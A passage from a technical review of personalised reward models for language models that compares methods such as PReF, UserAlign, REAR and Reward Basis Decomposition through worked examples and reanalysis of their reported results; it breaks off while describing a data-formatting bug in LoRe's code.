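This needs no iterative fitting, because the formula scores each head separately. The weights are always positive, so the method can represent a reversed taste only if the collection includes a reversed head, and Luo and colleagues say that both directions need to be considered. The weights also tend to be fairly even, so a fitted user is usually a blend of many heads. A head that always guesses with 50% confidence has a loss of 0.69. If 99 heads have this loss and one good head has a loss of 0.3, the good head gets only 1.5% of the total weight. Because L_i is an average, further comparisons make it more precise without concentrating the weights.

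The "users" in these experiments are benchmark categories, not people. Luo and colleagues gave the method five comparisons from an RPR category, or 15 from a RewardBench category, and then tested it on the same category. They also ran the same weighting procedure on 100 random directions, drawn in two ways.

| Embedding model and benchmark | Trained single head | Better set of random heads | PCA heads |
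|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, RPR | 71.4% | 84.8% | 90.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, RPR | 84.4% | 87.5% | 93.1% |
| Gemma-2B, RewardBench | 73.3% | 78.7% | 81.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, RewardBench | 87.1% | 86.8% | 88.5% |

The PCA heads do best in every row, but random heads account for about two-thirds of the improvement with Gemma-2B. Most of that gain must come from adapting to the category at all, since random directions contain no information about preferences. The advantage of PCA over random directions is between 2 and 6 percentage points. It is larger when the embeddings come from an ordinary chat model, Gemma-2-9B, where PCA heads score 79.6% on RPR and random heads 63.0%. (Luo and colleagues describe this as a 26% gain over the trained single head, but 26% is the relative gain over the random heads. The trained head scored 74.6%.)

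These categories are also easier to learn than individual people's preferences. All the comparisons in the humour category reward the same quality, so you can infer a lot about the rest from five of them. A person's choices vary with the prompt and are less consistent.

### Variance and the best response

PCA ranks directions by how much responses vary along them. A direction can rank high without changing which response is best for any user. Suppose a model can give three answers to a question. Two are on topic, one formal and one casual, and the third is off topic. Their scores for relevance and formality are (4, 0.5), (4, −0.5) and (0, 0). Four users have these weights and rewards.

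| Weights (relevance, formality) | Formal | Casual | Off topic | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 | formal |
| (2, 1) | 8.5 | 7.5 | 0 | formal |
| (0.5, −1) | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0 | casual |
| (2, −1) | 7.5 | 8.5 | 0 | casual |

If each user compares every pair once and picks the answer with the higher reward, relevance accounts for 96% of the squared differences between chosen and rejected answers. Subtracting the average first, as PCA normally does, reduces this to 88%, but relevance is still the first component. A developer who kept only relevance could not distinguish between the two on-topic answers and would give users the wrong one half the time, reducing their reward by 1 unit each time. Keeping only formality would give all four users their best answer.

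Ranking by variation between users gives the same misleading order. The reward gap between the formal and the off-topic answer has a variance of 9.25 across the four users, while the gap between the two on-topic answers has a variance of 1. The users differ most in how strongly they reject the off-topic answer, which none of them wants.

Relevance still belongs in the reward. If the off-topic answer were very formal, a system that scored only formality would recommend it to the first two users. But relevance doesn't have to be personalised here, because giving everyone a relevance weight of 1 would leave all four best answers unchanged. The system only has to learn each user's formality weight.

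The order of PCA's components also depends on the units of the embedding. Multiplying the formality scores by ten and dividing every user's formality weight by ten leaves all rewards, and therefore each user's best answer, unchanged. But the average squared difference in formality rises from 0.5 to 50, overtaking relevance at 10.7, and formality becomes the first component. The order therefore can't measure what matters to users.

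Kang instead treats a change as relevant to the decision if it can alter the best response. The matrix H in Kang's diagnostic suggests a practical alternative to ordinary PCA: analysing only the differences between each user's best and second-best responses when the margin is small. In this example those differences lie entirely along formality. However, a developer needs a reasonably accurate reward for each user to identify the best and second-best responses. One could start with many components, fit the users, and then use H to decide which components to keep personal.

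Luo and colleagues' results are consistent with the risk of keeping too few heads. Their best head for reasoning is the 33rd, and accuracy after adaptation keeps improving until they use about 100 heads. But with only three comparisons from a new category, fewer heads sometimes work better, because the weights are too uncertain for the extra heads to help.

### Keeping uncertainty about a user's weights

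LoRe and decomposed reward models both give a user one set of weights, whether the user has made three comparisons or three hundred. Lee and colleagues try to account for the difference in uncertainty with variational reward factorisation. A neural network turns each of the user's comparisons into a normal distribution, whose mean represents a taste and whose variance represents uncertainty about it. These distributions are then combined, with more influence given to those with lower variance. For example, means of 1 and 3 with variances of 1 and 4 combine into a mean of 1.4 with a variance of 0.8.

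Each component also has a normal distribution in the same space. The closer this distribution is to the user's, in both centre and spread, the larger the user's weight on that component. A new user needs no separate fitting, and computing the weights takes 0.6 milliseconds, compared with 83 to 114 milliseconds for methods that fit them step by step.

During training, the method also makes less confident predictions when the reward gap between two responses differs across a user's components. Suppose a user gives two components a weight of 0.5 each, and the gap is 3 on one and −1 on the other. The average gap is 1, so the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability is 73%. The variance of the two gaps is 4, so the method divides the average by √(1 + 4π/8), or about 1.6, which lowers the probability to 65%.

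This adjustment never changes which of two responses has the higher reward for given weights. Uncertainty can affect the best response only by changing the components or weights that the model learns. The formulas also capture less uncertainty than Lee and colleagues suggest. The combined variance depends on the individual variances but not on the centres, so it is the same whether two comparisons point to opposite tastes or agree. A user who is known to care equally about two components also gets the same cautious 65% as one whose weights are equal only because their preferences are unknown.

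Even so, the method had the highest accuracy in Lee and colleagues' tests, reaching 95.3% for very diverse users on PersonalLLM, 62.9% on TL;DR with 150 comparisons per training user and 61.8% on PRISM. These are gains of 4.9, 2.0 and 1.7 percentage points over the single shared reward. The average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies fell from 0.084 to 0.027 on PRISM, but rose slightly on TL;DR with 150 comparisons. When Lee and colleagues replaced the cautious loss with the ordinary one, accuracy on PRISM dropped to 58.2%, below the shared reward's 60.1%. On that dataset, how the model handles conflicting components during training seems to matter at least as much as having personal weights.

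### A preference component from the user's own words

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REAR*, avoid learning components from choices altogether. Their method applies when a user has stated a preference in words, such as "I dislike games". It splits the reward into a part that depends on the question alone and a part that depends on the stated preference:

reward = question part + α × preference part.

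The coefficient α is the balance that the model has already settled on in training. REAR replaces it with a larger one. Neither part is directly observable, but the method needs only the probability that the model gives a response y with and without the preference text p in the prompt. Leaving out a discount factor, its score is

log π(y|x) + λ [log π(y|x,p) − log π(y|x)],

where λ is the new balance divided by the old one (a single number, unrelated to the user weights λ_u). At λ = 1 the score is the log-probability that the model gives the response when it has read the preference. Higher values favour responses that the preference text makes more likely.

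Suppose a user who dislikes games asks for enjoyable ways to study mathematics, and adding this preference lowers the log-probability of a suggestion to play a maths game from −40 to −42 and raises that of a suggestion to study with friends from −45 to −44. At λ = 1, the game still scores higher, at −42 against −44. At λ = 20, the default in the experiments, the game scores −80 and studying with friends scores −25. Studying with friends scores higher whenever λ is above 5/3.

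The split reveals less about the model than it may appear to, because for any two sets of probabilities, one can define the preference part as whatever accounts for the difference. The size of the preference part is also arbitrary, since doubling it and halving α gives the same reward. The same ambiguity exists between V and the user weights, and the score avoids it by using only the ratio λ.

Choosing the best of 16 samples by this score raised the result of Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, from 67.0 to 74.1 on a test of following explicit preferences. When the model judged its own 16 samples instead, the result was 69.0. Using the score to guide a step-by-step search gave 77.7. On Multifaceted Bench, which has a separate marking scheme for each task, the gain was only 1.0 to 1.5 points. Results improved and then worsened as λ increased, because a very high λ gives the preference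 too much weight relative to the question.

LoRe and decomposed reward models are meant to discover tastes that the user hasn't put into words, which REAR can't do. But REAR makes it easy to check whether a stated preference matters for a particular prompt. If adding the preference text changes the log-probability of every candidate response by the same amount, the preference part cancels and no value of λ can change which response ranks first. In tests on mathematics problems, the gains survived when the researchers reworded a relevant preference and disappeared when they substituted an unrelated one.

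## Learning a new user's weights: PReF and UserAlign

A new user has usually not stated any preferences or made any choices, so the system has to ask questions. Two methods from 2025 differ in how much they need to learn from the answers. PReF (Personalization via Reward Factorization) estimates the user's weights and applies them to every later prompt. UserAlign searches a fixed set of candidates for the best response to a single prompt. It can stop asking once it has found that response, even if the weights are still largely uncertain.

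### How PReF learns its components

Like LoRe, PReF learns shared components from earlier users and then fits only a short list of weights for each new user. It starts from a table with a row for each earlier user and a column for each pair of responses. A cell contains 1 if the user preferred the first response and 0 if they preferred the second.

1. A singular value decomposition (SVD) approximates the table as the product of two much smaller ones. The first gives each user some starting weights, and the second gives each pair a starting difference on every component.
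2. A small language model learns to predict those differences from the text of the responses.
3. Training then adjusts the model and all the weights together, to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry model. A penalty keeps the weights small.

Because the reward multiplies weights by components, training from random starting values can reach very different solutions. Removing either the SVD start or the penalty made PReF's results vary more from one training run to the next. Without the SVD start, results varied most for new users.

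The table is only useful if several people have judged the same pair of responses, which almost never happens in PRISM. The developers therefore replaced the participants' choices with simulated ones. They took 2,262 controversial prompts and had a model rewrite one response to each to suit a randomly drawn participant. GPT-4o then role-played 50 participants per prompt, using their survey profiles, and chose between the original and the rewrite. This gave about 110,000 choices and filled 3% of the table. PReF's results on PRISM are therefore based on GPT-4o's simulated choices, which are probably more consistent than the participants' own.

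The developers' other dataset, Attributes, is entirely simulated. Each of its 84 users likes two traits, such as concision and formality, and makes 100 choices.

### Choosing the next question

PReF picks a new user's first question at random. After each answer, it refits the user's weights and works out how much the answers so far have revealed about each direction. A matrix H keeps track of this:

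H = βI + Σ p(1 − p) zzᵀ.

The sum runs over the questions already asked. For each question, z is the difference between the representations of the two responses, and p is the probability, under the fitted weights, that the user prefers the first response. β comes from the penalty on large weights. If the answer to a question was almost certain, p(1 − p) is close to zero, so the question adds almost nothing to H.

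The uncertainty about the user's reward gap for a possible next question with difference z is proportional to √(zᵀH⁻¹z), and PReF asks the question for which this value is largest. Suppose H has built up to 9 for formality and 1 for concision, with zeros off the diagonal. Two responses that differ only by 1 in formality give a value of 0.33, while two that differ only by 1 in concision give a value of 1, so PReF asks about concision. In the developers' tests, 15 questions chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones.

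The rule selects questions about whatever is least known about the user, whether or not the answer could change a response. After enough questions about tides, the most uncertain comparison would be the one between the astronomy book and the detective novel, because the four tides answers give no information about the interest weight. Asking about the books is useful if the user will want a book later, but it can't help with the tides prompt.

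PReF personalises responses without retraining the main language model for each user. On Attributes, a GPT-4 model writes several responses and the system returns the one with the highest estimated reward for that user. On PRISM, the system adjusts the model's next-token probabilities during generation to favour tokens that tend to lead to text with a higher estimated reward.

### What a few answers achieve

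With fewer than ten answers from a new user, PReF predicted simulated choices with an AUC 10–15% higher than that of a single shared reward. AUC is the probability that the model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Compared with the shared reward, PReF also increased the share of tailored responses that a model judged better than untailored ones, by around 10% on PRISM and more than 25% on Attributes.

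PRISM participants had also written instructions for how a language model should behave. Giving the model these instructions produced a win rate of 61.9% against untailored responses. PReF reached 76.7% after five answers and 80.2% after ten.

A separate reward model for each user did badly because it could not learn from other users. It needed more than 500 comparisons from one person to reach full performance, about 25 times as many as PReF. VPL, which summarises a user's choices with a neural network, did better. On Attributes, it scored 78% after 5 answers, against 77% for PReF, but it levelled off at 80% after 10 and 20 answers, while PReF rose to 83% and then 85%.

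PReF's developers also tested it on 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer made 15 comparisons chosen by PReF, using components learned from the simulated Attributes users. They then made 15 more, each between an ordinary GPT-4o response and a tailored one. To produce the tailored response, GPT-4o revised the ordinary one in many styles, and PReF picked the revision with the highest estimated reward. The tailored responses won 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%), though some volunteers almost always preferred them and others hardly ever did.

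This is encouraging for such a short set of questions, but it doesn't show how much the personal weights contributed. Volunteers might have preferred some of the revised styles whatever their own weights were. A comparison with revisions that PReF had chosen for a different volunteer would have tested this.

Lee and colleagues got much worse results for new users when they ran PReF on PersonalLLM. With very diverse simulated users, it predicted 94.4% of held-out choices for users in the training data, but only 81.1% for new ones. A single shared reward predicted 90.5% for new users. PReF probably estimated the new users' weights poorly from a few comparisons. These comparisons came from an existing dataset, so PReF may not have been able to choose its questions, and choosing them is one of its main strengths. Bad components are an unlikely explanation, because PReF predicted well for training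 users with the same range of tastes.

### UserAlign's stopping rule

UserAlign estimates a user's weights only as precisely as it needs to choose a response. Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues base it on best-arm identification in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025). This problem is usually described in terms of slot machines. A gambler wants to find the machine with the highest average payout in as few plays as possible, and doesn't need to know exactly how much the others pay.

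The language model first generates a pool of candidate responses to the prompt. UserAlign then repeats three steps.

1. It estimates the user's weights from the answers so far and takes the candidate with the highest estimated reward as the favourite.
2. It considers all the weights that are still compatible with the answers, and finds the challenger that could beat the favourite by the largest amount under any of them.
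3. If that amount is no more than a tolerance ε, it returns the favourite. Otherwise, it asks the user to choose between the two.

The tolerance is the largest regret allowed. A weight that contributes equally to every candidate cancels in step 2, so uncertainty about it never leads to another question.

Pădurean and colleagues give two definitions of "compatible". The first allows for Bradley–Terry noise and keeps all weights under which the recorded answers are not too improbable. It guarantees that regret is at most ε with a chosen probability, such as 95%. But with the 64-number representation used for text, it is so cautious that it rules out no weights after 199 comparisons. Their formula excludes a set of weights only if its total prediction loss exceeds the minimum by about 1,059, and the loss for weights of the permitted size can't exceed about 3.05 per comparison, or 607 in total.

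The main version of UserAlign assumes that a user's answers are consistent and free of noise. Each answer then rules out all the weights on one side of a plane, as in the cones described earlier. Pădurean and colleagues argue that this assumption is reasonable for short sessions about one task, in which people usually know what they want.

On the tides prompt, the two questions described earlier ("A or B?" and, only if A wins, "A or D?") identify the best answer even though all three weights remain unknown. Estimating U1's interest weight with a standard error of 0.2 would take about 280 answers to the book question, but the majority of three answers would pick the right book for U1 92% of the time.

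### How many questions UserAlign needs

Pădurean and colleagues tested UserAlign mainly on users simulated by GPT-4o-mini, which received a short description of a person and chose between responses. They ran it at temperature 0, which makes its answers nearly repeatable and so suits the assumption that users answer consistently. In the table, the win rate is how often the simulated user preferred the selected response to the model's default one.

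| Task | Candidates | Questions at ε = 0 | Win rate | Questions at ε = 0.5 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 20 | 19.1 | 98.7% | 11.4 | 100% |
| Travel | 20 | 20.7 | 100% | 11.6 | 94.7% |
| Mixed questions | 20 | 21.1 | 96.3% | 5.0 | 84.8% |
| Images | 40 | 49.3 | 94.7% | 34.1 | 86.0% |

At ε = 0, UserAlign asks no fewer questions than a plain knockout, in which each winner meets the next candidate. A knockout takes 19 questions for 20 candidates and 39 for 40, and it needs no representation of the responses. UserAlign saves no questions because a list of 64 numbers is long enough for all 19 differences among 20 responses to be independent. One comparison then implies nothing certain about another, except that if A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C, so every candidate but the best has to lose at least once.

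The number of questions falls when a small regret is acceptable or when fewer components differ between candidates, as on the tides prompt. Setting ε to 0.5, a sixth of the largest reward gap the method allows, cuts the number of questions on food and travel by more than 40%.

UserAlign is also useful when the pool is too large for a knockout. With 1,000 candidate responses about food, its selection beat the default response 86.7% of the time after 5 questions and 96.7% after 20. Fitting the weights to the answers to 20 random questions gave 82.7%. These figures don't show that UserAlign found the best of the 1,000, because many of the candidates may be better than the default.

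Pădurean and colleagues then recruited 960 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Half played an assigned character, and the others followed their own tastes. The table shows win rates for the second group.

| Task and number of questions | Random candidate | Random questions | UserAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, 5 | 43.8% | 73.3% | 79.2% |
| Food, 10 | 43.8% | 76.7% | 85.8% |
| Images, 10 | 42.3% | 78.3% | 79.8% |
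| Images, 20 | 42.3% | 79.2% | 82.4% |

Most of the improvement comes from asking any questions at all. Choosing them well adds at most 9 points on food and 2 or 3 on images, each with a standard error of 3 to 4 points. The study fixed the number of questions in advance to keep the comparison fair, so it didn't test the stopping rule on people. It also didn't compare UserAlign's choices with the candidate that most people liked best. If nearly everyone preferred one dinner suggestion to the default, UserAlign could win often by selecting it, without any personalisation.

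### One prompt or many

UserAlign asks fewer questions than PReF, but its result applies to only one prompt. At 11 questions per prompt, a user with 50 prompts would have to make 550 comparisons, while PReF's 15 questions would cover all 50. In the Mechanical Turk study, a session of 10 or 20 questions and a few final comparisons took 7.5 minutes on average. That may be reasonable for choosing the design of a game character, but few people would spend that long on an everyday question such as what to have for dinner.

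Weights estimated from earlier questions apply to a new prompt only if those questions covered the components that matter for it. The representation must also be right for the new user. If it isn't, correct weights can still lead to the wrong answer, as in the earlier example of someone who joined after training. UserAlign is less prone to this problem when it has the user compare the candidates directly, because the user's choice decides between them.

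A system could combine the two approaches by storing the limits that a user's answers place on their weights. If A wins both questions about tides, for example, the ratio of detail to accuracy must be between 0 and 0.4. If the best response to the next prompt changes only at a ratio of 0.6, no question is needed. If it changes at 0.2, one more question is enough. Later prompts would then need fewer questions, and the user would still never have to answer one about a weight that made no difference. UserAlign treats every prompt independently, and Pădurean and colleagues suggest future work on using a person's earlier answers.

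### When answers are noisy

UserAlign assumes that people answer consistently, which is risky when their preferences are weak. Under the Bradley–Terry model, U1 prefers A to B in 54% of choices and A to D in 52%. Asking U1 each tides question once would therefore find A, the best answer for U1, only 29% of the time. The average regret would be 0.11, though, because the answers U1 tends to confuse have similar rewards. Picking one of the four answers at random would give 0.19.

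An error in one comparison can reduce the final reward by more than the gap between the two answers compared. U4's best answer is D, and U4 prefers A to B by 0.36, but would still pick B in the first question 41% of the time. The system would then infer that U4 dislikes detail and return B without ever offering D, for a regret of 0.56.

UserAlign avoids repeating a pair, so it doesn't give the user a chance to correct a mistake. It also rarely detects one, because when the representation has enough dimensions to capture all the differences between candidates, some set of weights fits any answers that don't form a cycle (such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A). If no weights fit, UserAlign keeps only its current best estimate. The favourite is by definition the best response under that estimate, so no challenger can be ahead and the questions stop, just when another would be most useful.

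PReF handles noise better because it keeps the Bradley–Terry model, in which an unexpected answer shifts the estimate without ruling anything out. But it needs more answers to reach a confident estimate, and it may use them to estimate weights that don't affect any response the user will ask for. A compromise would be to use UserAlign's stopping test with a noise model less conservative than the theoretical one, and to repeat a question when the result depends on a single answer.

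### Starting from typical weights

Both methods have to begin with very little information about the user. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, try to make better use of a few existing choices by learning a good starting point. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling, has shared components and user weights like the others, but every new user begins with the same weights w₀ instead of zeros or random numbers. One small adjustment then fits the weights to that user's choices:

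w_u = w₀ + α Σ (1 − p) z.

Here z is the representation of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, p is the probability of that choice under w₀, and α sets the size of the step. Choices that w₀ already predicted have little effect on the weights. Suppose w₀ is (1, 0) and the user makes a choice with z = (−1, 1). Then p is 27%, so with α = 0.5 the new weights are about (0.63, 0.37).

Training simulates the arrival of new users. For each training user, the system makes this adjustment using 10% of their choices and tests the adjusted weights on the other 90%. It then changes w₀ and the components so that the adjusted weights predict that 90% better. Users whose choices remain hard to predict count for more, so that training doesn't serve only the majority.

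In *PerSPL*, Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) reran Meta Reward Modeling to compare it with their own method. The table gives held-out pairwise accuracy for new users.

| Dataset | Experiment by | Shared reward | Meta Reward Modeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Cai | 64.2% | 65.2% |
| TL;DR, 100 comparisons per training user | Cai | 67.8% | 69.6% |
| TL;DR, 100 comparisons per training user | Xu | 64.3% | 69.8% |
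| Chatbot Arena | Xu | 78.1% | 77.2% |

Meta Reward Modeling scored almost the same on TL;DR in both experiments. Its measured gain over the shared reward was three times as large in the second, by Xu and colleagues, because the shared reward did worse there. The shared reward's score also varied by several points between runs. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two chatbots and each new user supplied 12 comparisons, there was no gain.

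It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from personal weights. Cai and colleagues used step sizes of 0.001 and 0.005, so a user's weights stay close to w₀ unless the components take large values. Accuracy did rise when new users supplied more examples. Cai and colleagues also tested three versions with a part removed, but none used w₀ alone for new users, which would have measured the adjustment's contribution directly.

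Cai and colleagues emphasise their method's accuracy for the worst-served tenth of new users, which was 37.9% on PRISM, compared with 36.1% when each user's weights were trained independently. Chance could explain why both figures are below the 50% expected from guessing, even if these users' tastes are not unusual. If every user had a true accuracy of 65% and about ten test comparisons, roughly half the PRISM median, the bottom tenth would still score about 37%.

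Xu and colleagues' own method, PerSPL, supplements each user's choices with guesses about responses that nobody has rated. It fits a reward for the user, labels the responses for which its predictions of like or dislike are most confident, and trains again with these labels included. This requires comparing scores across prompts, but the Bradley–Terry model leaves each prompt's baseline score arbitrary, so PerSPL encourages the two scores in each rated pair to average zero. For new users, its accuracy was 70.1% on TL;DR and 81.0% on Chatbot Arena, higher than both the shared reward and Meta Reward Modeling, without asking anyone more questions.

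### Preferences that change

Cai and colleagues assume that a user's preferences stay the same, and they note that existing datasets contain only snapshots, which cannot be used to test a method that tracks changes. They evaluate only predicted choices, not the text a model would write using the reward. They leave noisy signals and asking users questions to future work.

A change in preferences matters only if it moves the user across a threshold between responses, as a rise in U1's detail weight from 0.3 to 0.5 would on the tides prompt. PReF is poorly suited to detecting such a change because each answer adds to H and none is removed. Its uncertainty about a user's weights shrinks even as the answers used to estimate them get older. Giving old answers less influence would let the uncertainty grow again, but the user would have to answer more questions. UserAlign doesn't have this problem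 between prompts because it starts afresh with each one.

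## Separating shared from individual preferences: Reward Basis Decomposition

A personalised reward can predict someone's choices without capturing anything specific to them. If nearly everyone prefers accurate answers, weights fitted to any user's choices will favour accuracy. Reward Basis Decomposition, a method from Eldagla and colleagues, separates shared preferences from individual ones. On PRISM and Community Alignment, the shared part accounted for all of the measurable gain in accuracy.

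### Splitting the weights

The method keeps LoRe's embedding e(x,y) and shared basis V, but writes each user's weights as a sum:

λ_u = w̄ + δ_u, so R_u(x,y) = e(x,y)ᵀV(w̄ + δ_u).

All users share the population term w̄, and Vw̄ is the population direction. The per-user term δ_u represents what is specific to user u.

In the first example of formal, short and casual responses, one user has weights of (2, 1) on formality and concision and the other has (−2, 1). Their average is (0, 1), so the per-user terms are (2, 0) and (−2, 0). Concision is therefore a shared preference and formality an individual one. Setting both per-user terms to zero gives everyone weights of (0, 1), so both users get the short response and lose 1 unit of reward. The model also can no longer predict who will choose formal over casual. The paper's main test is to fit the whole model, set every δ_u to zero in the same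 way, and measure how much accuracy on unseen pairs falls.

The sum alone doesn't determine the split, because one could add any amount to w̄ and subtract it from every δ_u. Two penalties settle the matter. The fit minimises the average Bradley–Terry loss over all pairs plus

a‖Vw̄‖² + b × (average over users of ‖Vδ_u‖²).

The first penalty limits the length of the population direction, and the second limits how far users depart from it. At the minimum, the average of the users' departures Vδ_u equals a/b times the population direction, because otherwise shifting a little from one to the other would lower the total penalty without changing anyone's reward. Eldagla and colleagues settled on a = 0.01 and b = 10, which makes the average departure a thousandth of the population direction. The population direction is then almost the average of all the users' directions.

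They chose these values on validation data, from a grid of 0.001 to 10 for each penalty. The chosen b is the largest value in the grid, so the validation data did not support letting users differ much. The evidence for that choice is weak, though, because neighbouring settings differed in accuracy by only about 0.1 percentage points.

### Removing the per-user terms

Eldagla and colleagues sampled 200 people with at least 50 usable pairs from the English-language data in Community Alignment. The median person had 225 pairs. One pick among four responses can yield three pairs, so the researchers split the data by conversation turn to keep the same response from appearing in both training and test pairs. They used 20% of turns for validation and 20% for testing. They fitted models with 1, 5, 8, 10 and 20 components, five times each.

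The base reward model, whose embeddings all the methods use, picked the preferred response in 64.0% of test pairs. With five or more components, Reward Basis Decomposition did 3.0 percentage points better. Setting every per-user term to zero changed accuracy by −0.0007 ± 0.0019, or about 6 pairs out of 9,010. (The paper gives the same figure both for the effect of removing the terms and for their contribution, which should have opposite signs, but a number this close to zero means the same either way.)

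In a model with one component, every user's direction is a multiple of the same vector, so a per-user term can change a ranking only by reversing it completely. This happened in 13 of 1,000 user fits.

PRISM has many more people and much less data on each. Eldagla and colleagues used 1,029 participants and 15,754 test pairs, with a median of 15 per person. On this dataset they report a different comparison, scoring each person's pairs once with that person's own direction and once with another randomly chosen user's. The difference was about zero, as it was on Community Alignment.

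The heavy penalty on per-user terms could guarantee these results. If it shrinks every δ_u almost to zero, removing these terms can't matter, and one user's direction works as well as another's. In a stability check, the individual directions were indeed practically the same as the population direction. But when the test was repeated with b at nine values from 0 to 16, the per-user terms contributed nothing detectable at any of them, including b = 0 (−0.0012 ± 0.0024). Restricting the test to the 141 people with at least 200 pairs, or the 37 with at least 250, didn't reveal a detectable contribution either.

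The run with b = 0 is less decisive than it looks, because early stopping was probably still limiting the per-user terms. Without that penalty, the objective would be lowest with the population term at zero and all the shared taste copied into each δ_u. Setting the per-user terms to zero would then leave no reward, and accuracy would collapse. It didn't, presumably because training stops once validation performance levels off, long before the fit reaches that point. Runs with a small positive b don't have this problem, but the smallest positive value in the sweep was 1.

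### Fitting a new user

The per-user terms are more likely to help in the few-shot test. Eldagla and colleagues fitted V and w̄ to 140 of the Community Alignment users, froze both, and learned only δ_u for each of the other 60. The table gives held-out pairwise accuracy, averaged over three runs.

| Pairs from the new user | Base reward model | Population direction | With a fitted per-user term | Change from fitting |
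|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 points |
| 10 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 points |
| 25 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 points |
| 50 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 points |

The population direction works as well for new users as for those who supplied the training data, and adding a personal term never improves on it. At 50 pairs, adding the term still does worse than the population direction alone, by a slightly larger margin than at 25, although the paper describes the difference as converging to zero with more pairs.

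A strong enough penalty would hold δ_u at zero and match the population direction exactly, so a clearly worse result at five pairs means that the penalty was too weak for so little data. Because the objective averages the loss over pairs, the penalty has the same relative strength with 5 pairs as with 50, although a user with 5 pairs needs a much stronger one. Better tuning could close the gap to the population direction but would not by itself produce a gain over it, and the table shows no gain even at 50 pairs.

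### What the shared direction contains

The population direction differs from the base reward model's own scoring direction (its head). On a single split, made separately from the runs above, it scored 63.3% on PRISM against 59.0% for the head, and 70.5% on Community Alignment against 63.6%. The two directions are nearly at right angles, with cosines of 0.01 and 0.05, yet their scores correlate at 0.63 and 0.75. Responses vary much more along some of the 4,096 dimensions than along others, so two directions can differ in all the dimensions with little variation and still rank responses similarly.

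The same thing happened when Eldagla and colleagues split 941 Community Alignment users in half and fitted a population direction to each half. The two directions had a cosine of only 0.37, but their scores had a correlation of 0.92. The direction from one half predicted the other half's choices with 67.0% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the other half's own direction. These users evidently share many preferences.

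That taste doesn't carry over well between datasets. The direction fitted to PRISM scored 59.8% on Community Alignment, lower than the head did. So "population" here means the people, prompts and responses of one dataset.

It is also unclear why the population direction outperforms an ordinary logistic regression trained on the same pairs without personal terms, which scored 57.6% on PRISM and 64.9% on Community Alignment. The population direction is a single list of 4,096 numbers, so a non-personalised model could represent it exactly. The advantage must therefore come from how the two were fitted. One possible explanation is stronger regularisation. Another is that the per-user terms account for some individual quirks during training, which makes the estimate of the average preference less noisy. In that case, they would be useful in training even though the finished model can do without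 them. Training with δ_u fixed at zero and everything else unchanged would distinguish between these explanations.

Eldagla and colleagues also tried to name the qualities that the population direction rewards. They had a language model write pairs of responses that differ in one quality, and used the average difference between their embeddings as that quality's direction. The population direction overlaps slightly with confidence, helpfulness, fluency, diversity and formatting, with cosines between 0.05 and 0.08. These names are unreliable, because the quality directions depend on which model writes the pairs. When a second language model followed the same instructions, its directions had an average cosine of 0.67 with the first model's, and the two for repetition pointed opposite ways.

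### Could the method have found individual tastes?

A null result means little if the method could not have detected individual tastes, so Eldagla and colleagues ran two controls in which they knew the right answer.

The first uses 60 simulated users, each of whom likes a few of ten qualities and dislikes a few others. All of them judge the same pool of 1,200 responses. If each user had judged responses written to suit them, one shared direction could have done well by detecting tailored responses, without any personalisation. The users disagree about 37% of the distinct pairs. On one split, a single shared direction predicted 52.2% of held-out pairs correctly, and a user's own direction predicted 91.1%. Over four runs, a user's own direction was 40 percentage points more accurate than another user's, while the difference on the real datasets was about zero.

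Even here, the method often failed to tell users apart. Eldagla and colleagues checked whether each fitted direction was closer to its own user's true direction than to any other user's, and only about half were. A model can fail this test and still predict choices well, since users with similar tastes make similar choices. But the result means that a fitted direction is a poor description of the person.

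The simulation is much easier than real life. Each user supplies 240 pairs on average and always picks the response with the higher reward. The researchers also dropped pairs that were nearly tied, and the simulated tastes are exact directions in the embedding that the method uses.

The second control adds an artificial preference to the real PRISM data. The researchers chose a direction r and removed each embedding difference's component along it. They then added a fixed multiple of r for half the users and subtracted it for the other half, so that the two groups had opposite preferences. The results below are for a random r with 15 pairs per user.

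| Strength of the planted taste | Held-out accuracy | Own direction | One shared direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.9% | 54.2% | 57.3% |
| 0.5 | 82.7% | 87.7% | 57.3% |
| 4 | 82.6% | 89.8% | 53.2% |

So 15 pairs are enough to learn a taste of this kind. But the planted taste is very strong. A strength of 0.5 means every pair differs along r by half the typical length of an embedding difference. In 4,096 dimensions, the typical component along a random direction is 1/64 of the length, so the planted one is about 32 times as large. It also appears in every pair and always agrees with the user's choice, whereas a real taste for, say, short answers is relevant to only some pairs, and people don't follow it every time. Because no strength between 0 and 0.5 was tested, the control doesn't show how weak a taste would have to be for the method to miss it.

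Both controls also fail to test whether the embeddings retain information about individual tastes. The embeddings come from a reward model trained on pooled preferences, and such training does little to preserve information about qualities that people disagree on. If the model discarded some of that information, no method that reads only its last layer can recover it. The controls would miss this loss because the planted taste is added after that layer and the simulated users' tastes are defined as directions within it.

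### The correction to LoRe

The null result conflicts with LoRe's published results on PRISM, which were 71.0% accuracy for LoRe and 62.5% for a shared reward. Eldagla and colleagues ran LoRe's public code and found two faults in it.

The more serious one is in the formatting of the data. The code stored each chosen response as plain text and each rejected response as a list with one item. When it turned these into input for the reward model, a chosen response might read

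Drink more water.

while a rejected one read

['Drink more water.']

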